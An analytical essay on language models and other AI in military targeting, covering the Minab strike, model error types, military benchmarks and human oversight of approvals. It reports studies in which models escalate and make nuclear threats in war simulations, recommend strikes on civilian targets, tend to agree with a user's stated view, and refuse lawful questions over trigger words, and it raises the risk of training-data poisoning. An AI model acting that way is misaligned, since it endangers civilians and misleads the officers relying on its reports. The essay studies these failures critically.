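A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding covered the Minab strike and another on Lamerd the same day. The mission said that the failure to verify the school's status "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

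Nobody has publicly shown that Claude or any other language model contributed to the strike. The officials blamed reliance on the AI embedded in Maven, a description that could cover object detectors, the algorithm that ranks weapons and the language models. The detailed account of what went wrong comes from unnamed officials, and the Pentagon is withholding the document that could confirm it.

A language model could plausibly have made things worse. benvanroo points out that an old date or an empty field is easy to see in a table, but a model may turn the same entry into a confidently worded paragraph about a naval facility and leave the date out. He calls it an open question whether this happened at Minab. The known facts of an old database entry, a short deadline and a missing review are enough to explain the strike without a language model.

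### Does AI reduce civilian harm?

Supporters of military AI argue that better information leads to fewer mistakes, which is reasonable up to a point. An officer who can see every report on a building is more likely to discover that it is a school, and if software saves 43 minutes on a target, the officer can spend that time checking it. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgement, but it offers no error rates to support this.

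Whether the saved time makes strikes safer depends on how commanders use it. In the example above, a staff can still spend an hour on each target and use most of it for checking, or it can prepare 3.6 times as many targets. In the second case, the share of wrong targets has to fall by 72 percent to keep the number of wrong strikes from rising. Before the attack on Iran, the administration wanted many targets on a short deadline, and Hegseth had already removed most of the staff who specialised in checking for civilians. Under those conditions, there was little reason to expect faster software to reduce harm.

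Maven may have prevented mistakes elsewhere that don't appear in the public record. A strike that an officer cancels after seeing a playground in an image doesn't usually make the news. But the Pentagon has the records needed to test whether Maven prevents mistakes and hasn't published them. A fair test would compare strikes prepared with and without the software, under the same rules of engagement and against similar targets, and investigate deaths in both groups with equal care.

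Palantir's response to Minab offers a more specific version of the claim. The company has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. They have already caught some anomalies, according to one unnamed person familiar with the work. This is a sensible use of the software, since a program can easily find an old date on a target entry. But "some anomalies" gives neither their number nor the share that were real errors, and there is no figure for the errors the new functions missed. benvanroo proposes putting entries known to be out of date into a database and counting how many the system flags. This test would help, and Palantir or the Pentagon could run it outside combat.

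## What mistakes do the models make with military data?

Language models sometimes add claims that their sources don't support, leave out important information, and present old or wrong data confidently. They also do worse on unfamiliar material, poorly indicate how reliable their answers are, and tend to agree with views the user has expressed. Most measurements of these errors come from civilian text. Public tests with military material mostly cover doctrine and law or put models in charge of imaginary countries, so there seems to be no public error rate for intelligence summaries.

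### Added claims and small distortions

A model can hallucinate because the most likely next words aren't always supported by the source. For example, a patrol note from a brickworks might mention "three covered lorries and an escort". Similar reports often name the escort vehicle, so the model may write "three covered lorries escorted by an armoured car", and the invented detail reads as smoothly as the rest.

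Error rates vary widely with the task and, as Roig's tests showed, with the length of the documents. *LLM Harms* (2025), a review, cites a rate of about 3 percent for GPT-4 when summarising documents, though both the figure and the model are old. Johansson and Riihonen found that Copilot summarised a mission report well, but they gave no error rate.

Summaries of clinical trials did worse in *Faithful by Design* (2026). One annotator scored 51 pairs of outputs on six kinds of faithfulness, from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims had the lowest average score, 1.55. With only one annotator and 51 pairs, the exact rate is uncertain, but the result is a warning for intelligence work, where reports also contain many cautious statements that a summary can easily overstate.

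A model can distort a report without inventing facts. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), automatic checkers can catch coarse errors such as a swapped name or a lost "not", but they still struggle with changed quantities, reversed causes and reordered events. For example, a summary might change "the guards left after the lorries arrived" to "the lorries arrived after the guards left". Both sentences contain the same words, so a program that looks for matching words would miss the change. A commander reading the second version would think the site was unguarded when the lorries arrived.

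### What a summary leaves out

An omission is harder to spot than an added claim because there is no sentence to check. A short summary has room for only a few facts, and a model tends to keep the kinds of facts that summaries in its training data kept, which favours main events over exceptions.

*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) is a rare test of language models on military material. It uses 2,638 open questions drawn from American doctrine and ten years of official defence news, and a language model marked the answers out of 100. GPT-5 scored 73 for correctness and 65 for completeness. All 11 models tested scored lower for completeness than for correctness.

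These are marks, not error rates, and the questions seem to test a model's knowledge of doctrine rather than its ability to summarize reports. The clinical-trial summaries showed the opposite pattern, scoring 2.71 out of 3 on selective reporting, much better than on unsupported claims. An army can't assume which type of error will be more common in its own reports.

### Old data in confident prose

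A language model can't determine for itself whether its data are true or whether it lacks relevant context, as *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) points out. If a database entry from 2016 lists a building as a barracks, a faithful summary will call it a barracks even if that is no longer true. The strike on the school at Minab began with an outdated entry of this kind, though nobody has shown that a language model handled that entry.

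Checking citations doesn't help here, because the source does contain the claim. The analyst needs the date of the source, which ordinary software can attach to every passage, and other evidence, such as a recent image.

The information a model learned in training can also be out of date. For example, a brigade's headquarters may have moved to another town since the model was trained. If the search finds no recent report on the brigade, the model may give the old location.

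### Unfamiliar language, terrain and equipment

Models work best on material that resembles their training data. Simmons-Edler and colleagues use the term "brittleness" for a rapid drop in performance on other material, which is sometimes caused by a change that a person would consider irrelevant. In one of their examples, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

Broad training doesn't always prevent this. Developers might train a system on many landscapes but tune and test it only in temperate Europe. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that it may then perform badly in the tropics, even though its training data included them, because the tuning fitted it too closely to the test conditions. Their main concern is AI weapons, but a language tool could fail in the same way if developers tuned it on reports from one headquarters and then used it in another region.

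Text can also be unfamiliar to a model, for example when it contains a local dialect or a unit's private slang, or mentions a drone that entered service after training ended. *LLM Harms* cites audits of machine translation in which the hallucination rate was three times as high for Amharic as for English. An army is likely to have few linguists who know such a language and could catch the extra errors.

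### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Suppose a model identifies 50 vehicles with 90 percent confidence and 35 of the answers are right. Its accuracy is 70 percent, so it is overconfident by 20 points. It identifies another 50 with 60 percent confidence and gets 30 right, which is perfect calibration. A standard measure averages these gaps:

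calibration error = Σ (answers at this confidence level / all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

In the example, the result is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 points. To compute it, someone has to establish the right answers, which is difficult when the vehicles are behind enemy lines.

When a model writes "90 percent confident", it generates that phrase the same way as the rest of the answer. Training a model to predict the next token doesn't by itself ensure that such answers are right nine times in ten. Intelligence staffs also use words such as "likely" with agreed meanings, so a model that rewrites "possibly a launcher" as "likely a launcher" has changed the assessment. The military benchmarks discussed below grade the answers but not the confidence, so an officer can't use them to learn how often a model is right when it writes "likely".

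Asking a question again in different words is an easy but partial check on a model's answer. *LLM Harms* cites a test in which 20 percent of answers reversed when researchers rephrased the prompt without changing its logic. Answers that reverse deserve little confidence, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

### Agreement with the user

Developers usually fine-tune models to give answers that human raters prefer. If the raters prefer answers that match their own opinions, the training also rewards agreeing with the user. An officer who types "we think the brickworks is a missile store, so summarise the evidence" may get a summary that favours that conclusion. "What is the brickworks used for?" is a safer prompt because it doesn't suggest an answer.

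There seems to be no published rate for this error on military text, though a headquarters could measure it quite easily. Staff would give a model the same reports twice, once with a note that the commander suspects a missile store and once with a note that he suspects a brick depot. They would repeat this for many sites and count how often the model's conclusion changed to match the note.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

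A model with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if real targets are rare. Suppose a headquarters receives 10,000 reports, of which 100 concern real targets. The model flags 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,900. That makes 95 correct flags and 198 false ones, so about a third of the 293 flags are correct.

In general, let b be the share of reports that concern real targets, d the share of those that the model finds, and f the share of the other reports that it wrongly flags. Then

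share of flags that are right = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The table keeps the model the same and changes only the number of real targets.

| Reports on real targets, out of 10,000 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 200 | 5% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |

A test set in which half the reports concern real targets would therefore make the model look far better than it would be in use. Overall accuracy is also misleading. With 100 real targets, the model classifies 98 percent of reports correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99 percent.

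The 293 flags are useful as a reading list because analysts can read 3 percent of the reports and miss only five of the 100 that matter. They would make a very poor target list, because two out of three entries would be wrong. For 90 percent of the flags to be right, the model would have to flag only about 0.1 percent of the irrelevant reports instead of 2 percent.

A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags to 96 percent only if its mistakes were independent of the first model's. That is unlikely if both use the same outdated entry.

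### Tests on doctrine and the laws of war

Multiple-choice tests are the easiest way to examine a model on military material. An early collection, described in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024), includes questions from US Army officer tests, so researchers can compare a model's score with a person's. But these tests can't show whether a model would invent an armoured car or leave out a date when writing text, because it only has to pick a letter.

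SALUTE also has 973 multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 answered 92 percent correctly, while small open-weight models without special training scored between 63 and 78 percent. GPT-5 had an advantage because Park and colleagues also used it to filter the questions, which probably removed any whose official answer it rated as wrong.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. One question is about what limits an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that the unit must take feasible precautions. The models, mostly small or older ones, scored between 81 and 95 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing among the three options.

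Refusals were rare, but Johns and colleagues found that words such as "engage" could trigger them even when the question was about lawful conduct. An analyst who asks one question can see a refusal, but a refusal in a batch of 600 reports could leave a gap that nobody notices.

Recognising a rule on a list is easier than applying it to a complicated situation. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what nine models recommended in 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Some scenarios involved human shields or a military target beside a protected building. The table gives the share of legal tests in which each model's recommendation complied with the law, and the share of applicable legal limits that it mentioned.

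| Model | Complied with the law | Mentioned the legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 89% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 39% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31% | 25% |

Models that missed more of the limits also made unlawful decisions more often. The small models frequently approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them. This matters for data processing as well as planning, because identifying a hospital is partly a reading task. If a summary omits the hospital, even a careful officer could make the same bad decision.

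Small models are also the ones a unit without a data centre can run. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B to fit more easily on a small computer, its compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 percent.

The ranking at the top of the table is less certain. Claude, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek also judged the answers, using checklists written by military lawyers, so each helped grade its own. The paper also dates all its tests to January and February 2026, but GPT-5.4 Pro came out in March. The gap between large and small models is much too wide for either problem to explain.

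### Models in charge of imaginary countries

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) is the best-known study of models as military advisers, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Rivera and colleagues gave one model at a time control of eight imaginary countries for 14 days. For each country, the model chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in three scenarios. All five escalated, with no predictable pattern. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not fine-tuned with human ratings escalated the most.

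Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral scenario with a small open-weight model, Mistral-7B, to test whether simple changes would help. They lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, and in separate runs added short instructions to the prompt. The escalation score gives each action points, from −2 for steps towards peace to 60 for nuclear attack.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
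|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Lowest temperature | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to balance aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment weakens the claim that escalation is a fixed property of the models, but it covers only one model, and some escalation remained in every version. They also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that surrendered everything would have scored well. The experiment also shows that a few dozen words of instruction can substantially change a model's recommendations. An instruction that favoured attack might push them towards escalation, although the researchers didn't test one.

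Newer models also escalate in simulations. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) placed GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini in nuclear crises, and all three made nuclear threats. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation randomly made its chosen action more severe.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera and colleagues' design to study which targets models choose. In each simulation, the same model ran six countries, which chose up to three actions on each of 14 turns. The 30 available actions included strikes on five military targets, five purely civilian ones, such as hospitals, and five with both military and civilian uses, such as power plants. Deliberately attacking a civilian target breaches the principle of distinction in the laws of war. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model.

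| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About 67% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About 17% | 0.90 |

A simulation could contain up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA's 3.47 strikes were only about 1.4 percent of the possible total. Because the models had so many chances to act, a bad choice that was rare for any single action became common over a whole simulation. The strikes also became more harmful, with average estimated civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. GPT-4o had answered 95 percent of the legal questions in *ARMOR 2025* correctly, so a high score on a test of rules is weak evidence about what a model will recommend.

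Drinkall acknowledges that a menu on which half the actions were strikes may have encouraged violence. The study also had no human group for comparison. Its results can help rank the models, though the difference in the number of civilian strikes was statistically clear only between LLaMA and Gemini. The simulations can't predict how often a model would recommend an unlawful strike to a real headquarters.

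### From simulated crises to real reports

These studies are most relevant to the last step of the brickworks example, in which a model drafts courses of action. Drinkall similarly distinguishes software that combines battlefield data from software that suggests what to do, and tests only the second. Whether a model bombs hospitals in a game may not predict how accurately it translates a radio call or whether it leaves the date out of a database entry.

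Two findings probably do carry over. Small changes in a prompt can greatly change the output, and different models respond differently to the same material. Both give an army more reason to repeat its tests whenever it rewrites a standard prompt or changes supplier.

### The case against commercial models in targeting

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that armed forces may need to keep commercial foundation models out of military systems altogether. It says policymakers have focused on whether AI could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon and have neglected its use in surveillance and targeting, which already puts civilians at risk.

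They argue that commercial models learn from personal data, which can help to identify and track people, and that no reliable method removes those data afterwards. Neural networks also fail on tasks unlike their training data. Some companies propose producing targeting reports from public posts and news, which contain many errors and deliberate falsehoods. They add that an army can't trace all the data and human labour that went into a commercial model, although traceability is a basic requirement for other safety-critical systems. An adversary could therefore have planted harmful material in the training data without the army's knowledge.

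The claim about unfamiliar tasks is too strong if it means that models always fail on them, since RT-2 completed most of its unseen tests. GPT-5's score of 92 percent on SALUTE is weak evidence for or against the claim, because the model's training data may well have included the public doctrine behind the questions.

A headquarters could reduce the risk by using a model only to translate, search and summarise, while people identify targets and propose strikes. The results from the simulated crises would then matter much less, but some risk would remain because a summary can still leave out a hospital.

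Source links are another partial answer, since they let an analyst check a claim against a report. But they don't let the analyst trace the data that shaped the model, which is the kind of traceability Khlaaf and colleagues mean.

The most direct way to answer the objection about accuracy is to train and test models on military data. Park and colleagues trained an open-weight model with 8 billion weights on doctrine and defence news, and its multiple-choice score rose from 72 to 86 percent. Some of the gain may come from practice with the question style, since the same process produced the training examples and the test. Khlaaf and colleagues themselves want developers to make narrow claims that a test could prove false. One such claim would be that a model finds 95 percent of reports about launchers in Russian intercepts from a particular region and wrongly flags no more than 2 percent of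 the rest. An army could check this on old reports whose correct answers it now knows, including a realistic share of irrelevant reports.

The security objection is harder to answer because a planted fault might appear only in circumstances the testers didn't try, so a good test score can't rule it out. A military model built from scratch would let the army control the training data, but Khlaaf and colleagues warn that it would still make mistakes and that outsiders might still extract data from its outputs.

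## What is left for human judgement when a model prepares the decision?

An officer still approves or rejects each strike, but a model that searches, summarises and ranks determines what the officer sees, in what order and in what words. Much of the judgement behind an approval therefore happens before the officer looks at the screen. The approval is a real check only if the officer has access to the underlying evidence and time to examine it.

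Manson gave Hendrix a rough count of how people's roles were changing, based on her reporting in 2023 and 2024. The decision cycle that Maven's developers worked with involved people at six points. Computers were replacing people at three of these points, and a person was becoming a supervisor at one. The commander still made the final decision to strike. The count mostly predates Claude's arrival in Maven, so language models may have taken over more of the cycle since.

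### The same approval from reports and from a summary

Suppose an officer must decide whether to strike a shed at the brickworks. The evidence is a radio call about four *izdeliya*, a patrol note ("He thinks it was three lorries, but it was dark"), a satellite image taken 12 days earlier and an informant's claim that the crates contain bricks. A model condenses all this to "Four launchers probably reached the north shed on 9 May" and adds three strike options.

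| Judgement | Working from the reports | Working from the model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| What is relevant? | The officer chooses which reports to open | The search software has chosen |
| How sure are the sources? | The officer reads "he thinks" and "it was dark" | The officer reads "probably" |
| Do the sources agree? | The officer sees the claim about bricks | The claim is missing |
| How old is the evidence? | The image has a date on it | The summary has no date for the image |
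| What could be done? | The officer and staff think of options | The officer picks from three |
| Should the strike go ahead? | The officer decides | The officer decides |

A formal account of who decided includes only the last row. An officer working from the reports would probably ask for a new image, but one working from the summary has no obvious reason to.

Even before language models, commanders rarely worked from raw reports. Their staffs summarised for them, and a tired analyst can leave out a date too, so it is fairer to compare a model's summary with an analyst's. An analyst who has read the patrol note can explain how unsure the soldier sounded, and an officer who has worked with her for months knows whether she tends to overstate things. A model's account of its own confidence is a less reliable guide. One bad prompt can also change "possibly" to "probably" in every summary that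 day, whereas twenty analysts are unlikely to make the same mistake. But an analyst with a short deadline might have read only the English reports, so the model's summary could still be better.

### The people who set up the software

Some of the judgement moves to people the officer may never meet. Meyer argues in *Doing AI* (2024) that algorithmic decision support always involves a series of human decisions, most of them unstated. In targeting software, somebody decides which databases to connect, how many passages a search returns and how to rank the results.

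If an officer has time to examine only the site that software ranks first, the ranking formula determines which site that is. Site A has a military value of 9 out of 10, and the evidence gives a 50 percent chance that it holds a launcher. Site B has a value of 6 and a 90 percent chance. If the software ranks by value alone, the officer examines A. If it multiplies value by probability, A scores 4.5 and B scores 5.4, so the officer examines B. With a language model, the formula may be no more than the words "most important first" in a prompt, in which case nobody has decided how much weight to give uncertainty.

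### The case that people remain in control

The American military maintains that commanders always make the final call, GZERO Media reports. Palantir likewise says that its software does not make decisions about lethal force and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian article based on Reuters reporting. The Pentagon's argument for using AI is that it sifts data so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster", according to a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Pentagon Official Admits Musk AI Tool Grok Was Used to Help Fire*.

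The best argument for this software is that it can make an approval better informed and easier to trace. People told Manson that Maven could improve accountability because it tags every piece of data. After a bad strike, an investigator could look up what information the officer had. That would be an advantage over printouts from separate terminals, provided somebody examines the records.

CSIS claims that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, and bases this on the interface, which lets users assign tasks and check the detectors' labels. These features show that an officer can check the machine's work, but not how often officers do so or how many errors they catch. CSIS also writes that Maven makes validation "quick and straightforward". Faster validation is an improvement if checking a label used to mean walking to another terminal, but it could also mean that people now approve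 labels with little scrutiny.

Official statements about speed are just as hard to interpret. In June 2026, Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said under oath that Maven had enabled American forces to use more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Gungor (2026) reports in *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* that Stanley credited a government version of xAI's Grok with greatly increased efficiency. Stanley was arguing against closing gas turbines that power xAI's data centre, so he had a reason to stress how much the military needed Grok.

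The legal scholars Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) later wrote in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that Grok had "generated" 2,000 targets. Stanley's quoted words don't establish that. Grok may have proposed targets, or it may have summarised reports about targets that people had already chosen, which would have left much more of the judgement to them.

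### "Accept, accept, accept"

Manson's best-known example, by contrast, is an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little idea why it had flagged them. According to GZERO Media's summary of her view, the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check.

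This is a second-hand account of one unnamed soldier, and it leaves unclear whether an object detector or a language model had flagged the targets. Accepting a potential target also comes before approving a strike, so other people may have examined the targets afterwards. And if nearly all the targets were real, clicking quickly may have been reasonable.

There is some reason to doubt that they were. In 2024, Maven's algorithms could reportedly identify a tank correctly about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026). These figures don't show what share of the objects labelled "tank" were something else, but software with that record needed a careful human check. The targeter's change of mind is the most worrying part of the story, because he began as the kind of person an army would want in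 the job. Experiments on automation bias, covered in the next section, are a better guide to how common his behaviour is.

### How approval can remain while judgement shrinks

Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that these systems do more than assist people, because they increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. In the example of the two sites, an officer can reject Site A but may never learn that Site B exists if the software shows only the top result. Their case study is based on reports of Israel's use of AI since October 2023 and depends on the quality of those reports.

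Woodcock and Dorsey describe how software changes the officer's job. It shortens the time for each decision, increases the number of decisions and presents its results in fluent language that hides how it reached them. People stay in the process, but they increasingly approve outputs instead of questioning the underlying intelligence. Woodcock and Dorsey therefore defend friction, meaning the delays that give people room to check and doubt. An analyst who has to phone another unit for a recent image loses ten minutes, but the person on the phone may mention that the building is now a school. If software fetches the image automatically, the analyst saves that time but loses the chance to hear this from the other unit.

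Some delays were useful, but many were not. Carrying printouts between terminals, for example, seldom led anyone to examine a target more carefully. A force that wants both speed and judgement has to work out which delays included a check and keep some version of them.

The school at Minab shows that judgement can also fail long before software speeds anything up. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency target analyst who said in a Sky documentary that staff were supposed to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but that records went years without review. He added that the agency had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. If he is right, officers were approving strikes from a database that many of its own analysts distrusted. Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI didn't necessarily create the error.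 They criticise it for turning old data into strikes faster and leaving fewer chances to notice the problem.

The RUSI paper also treats Minab as a human error and insists that commanders, analysts and technicians remain accountable. It still warns that technology could drive decisions instead of supporting them, because people and machines work at different speeds. But it says the degree of human oversight in Iran is unclear, so the warning doesn't establish that technology drove decisions there.

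Simmons-Edler and colleagues make another version of the argument in a 2024 paper on autonomous weapons. Citing the political scientist Ingvild Bode, among others, they write that "human in the loop" once implied hands-on remote control but can now mean that a person presses a "go" button with minimal insight into what the machine is doing. This description fits targeting software when the officer sees only a recommendation, but less well when the officer can open the video and reports behind it and has time to read them.

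Witnesses told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes the danger as judgement that is "procedural rather than genuinely reflective". One way to tell the difference is to ask officers why they approved a target and see whether they can give reasons from the evidence or say little more than that the system recommended it.

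### Lavender and the 20-second check

Lavender, the Israeli system that rated people in Gaza as suspected militants, is the most detailed public case of people approving a machine's suggestions with little scrutiny. According to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, which relays the original report in +972 Magazine, the software learned from training data which characteristics to look for and then searched for them in the general population. Someone with several of these characteristics received a high rating and became a potential target. Because Lavender was not a general-purpose language model, it is evidence about how people approve a machine's suggestions, but not about how well a language model reads reports.

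The journalist Yuval Abraham published the account in April 2024, drawing on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand involvement (The Washington Times, 2024). According to the passage quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without having to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male.

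That check could catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a man. IBTimes UK reports that internal reviews put the error rate at 10 percent or more. If that rate applied to all 37,000 people, at least 3,700 entries were wrong, and nearly all the men among them would have passed the check.

The Israeli military disputed the account. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' claims, reports that the military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. A military spokesman quoted by UPI (2024) said that analysts had to conduct an independent analysis, and that an intelligence officer and a field commander both had to approve every target. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, call the use of such tools only "a very preliminary" part of the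 process, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024).

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the spokesman described what the rules required and the officers described what they did. UPI also quotes an officer who spent 20 seconds on each target "at this stage", so later checks may have followed. But those checks would help a wrongly marked man only if somebody asked again whether he was a militant. If they covered only his location, the choice of weapon and the expected harm to civilians, then the 20-second review was the only human check on whether he was a militant.

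Somebody may also have settled part of the question of civilian harm in advance. The Washington Times repeats a Guardian report that, early in the war, two sources had permission to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant. An officer with a fixed allowance like that could treat the question as answered before looking at a particular house.

The officer quoted by UPI also said he handled dozens of targets. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, so this task alone did not fill his day. The Brennan Center cites media investigations that found Israeli analysts were under immense pressure to approve targets quickly. Such pressure, or rules that require only a quick look, can lead analysts to spend 20 seconds on a check even when they have time for a longer one.

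No later independent reporting seems to refute the 20-second accounts. The case against them is mainly the military's denial and arguments about where Lavender fits in the process. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the systems, but that the evidence suggests the military put speed ahead of accuracy. Accounts from six officers with first-hand experience are stronger evidence than the account of Manson's single targeter. But the 20-second figure comes from only one or two of the six, so it may not be typical.

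### Minutes per target

The number of targets limits the time for judgement. A targeting cell of 20 people, as in the American exercises of 2023 and 2024, has 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes a day if each person works one 12-hour shift. The table divides this total by the claimed daily capacity of Maven before and after language models, and by the 500 targets a day implied by Stanley's statement. The last column assumes that a single officer has to approve every target in one shift.

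| Targets a day | Working time per target, 20 people | Approval time per target, one officer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.8 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 5,000 | 2.9 minutes | 9 seconds |

This calculation combines figures from different settings, so it is an illustration, not a measurement of any real headquarters. It assumes that all 20 people only review targets, and a real force would have more than one cell.

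It is still useful for judging what an approval could involve. Reading the model's one-page summary of the brickworks and the 15 reports it cites takes about 14 minutes, which one person could just about manage at 1,000 targets a day. At 5,000, the same person could read only the summary and two of the reports, and would have no time to request a new image or ask a colleague. A single officer approving all 5,000 would have less time per target than the 20 seconds the Israeli officer spent.

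The average time per target can mislead, because the cell doesn't have to give every target equal time. With 1,000 targets, it could spend five minutes on each of 900 routine ones and still have 99 minutes for each of the 100 doubtful ones. But the staff would have to know which were doubtful. The database had listed the site at Minab as a military facility for years, so they would probably have treated it as routine.

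### When saved time goes into judgement

Software that gathers data can leave people more time to think. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that nearly any decision process that uses large amounts of varied data can benefit from decision support. People also can't judge material they never see. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* notes that many militaries consider people unsuited to reviewing so much data unaided.

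If Cukor is right that gathering data takes 97 percent of an analyst's time, an analyst who spends an hour on each target has 1.8 minutes for analysis. With software that gathers data ten times faster, the analyst could still spend an hour on each target and have 54 minutes for analysis, or keep analysis at 1.8 minutes and finish nearly eight targets an hour.

The argument therefore holds when a commander limits the number of targets to what the staff can examine, or adds reviewers as the number grows. Officers also need access to the original reports and the freedom to reject a target without being blamed for slowing the operation. The short deadline and the staff cuts before the attack on Iran suggest that these conditions were not met there.

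Even then, some judgement may be lost when analysts no longer gather the information themselves. An analyst who has to find an image usually notices its date, and one who reads 20 reports to find three useful ones learns how reliable the informants are. A headquarters could restore part of this by requiring someone to open the newest image and at least one original report before each approval. This would take a few minutes per target, which is feasible at 500 targets a day but would use up all the available time at 5,000.

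Outsiders can't tell how American forces have used the time they saved. Manson told Hendrix that the military would have to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to check each target. It seems to have published neither figure for the war in Iran.

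## How well do people check a machine's advice?

In experiments, people reject most wrong advice when they can compare it with the evidence. When an AI gave wrong advice about an aircraft, cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, followed it roughly one time in twelve, and young civilians nearly one time in five. But that advice was a single word that participants could check against a picture, and a language model's one-page summary is much harder to check.

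### Four possible outcomes

Suppose software labels a vehicle at the brickworks as a launcher, and an officer has to decide whether to believe it.

| | The officer follows the advice | The officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| The advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Automation bias also covers a case outside the table, in which the software flags nothing and the officer therefore misses a real launcher.

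An officer who rejects everything never follows wrong advice, so a low rate of automation bias doesn't by itself show good judgement. Suppose 95 of 100 flagged vehicles are real launchers. The artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" would let through all five errors. A colleague who rejected every fifth vehicle without looking would stop about one of those errors but also reject about 19 real launchers. Checking helps only if people are more likely to reject wrong advice than right advice.

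### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

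The opposite happened in 2003, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. People also made mistakes, and established practice favoured the automated settings.

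Neither system used a foundation model, but the two cases show why a general instruction to trust machines more, or less, is a poor remedy. More trust might have saved the airliner, but it would have made accidents like those involving the Patriots more likely.

### The aircraft test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets sort aircraft into friendly and enemy by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, each cadet judged ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. The last five were harder, and some completely hid one of the three features.

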